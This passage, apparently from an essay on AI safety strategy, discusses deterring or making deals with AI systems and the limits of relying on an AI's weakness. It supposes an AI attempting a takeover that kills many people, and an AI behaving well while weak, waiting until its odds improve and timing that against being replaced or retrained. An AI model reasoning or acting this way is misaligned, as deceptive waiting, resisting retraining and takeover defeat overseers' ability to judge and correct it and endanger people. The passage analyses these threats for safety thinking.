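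Carlsmith is most optimistic about such offers to weaker AIs, which have less chance of simply taking what they want. He thinks people should be very wary of threatening to punish an AI that misbehaves, for both moral and practical reasons. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than humans. Their doubt counts less against using partial limits on weaker AIs, because a takeover attempt would be risky for them.

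Relying on an AI's weakness also requires the AI to judge its own chances of success reasonably well. If it overestimates them, it may make an attempt that fails but kills many people. An AI that expects its limit to disappear may also behave well in the meantime. If its chance of success is 20 per cent now but will be 50 per cent next year, it has a good reason to wait, unless it expects people to replace or retrain it first. Its good behaviour this year would be poor evidence about what it will do once the limit has gone.
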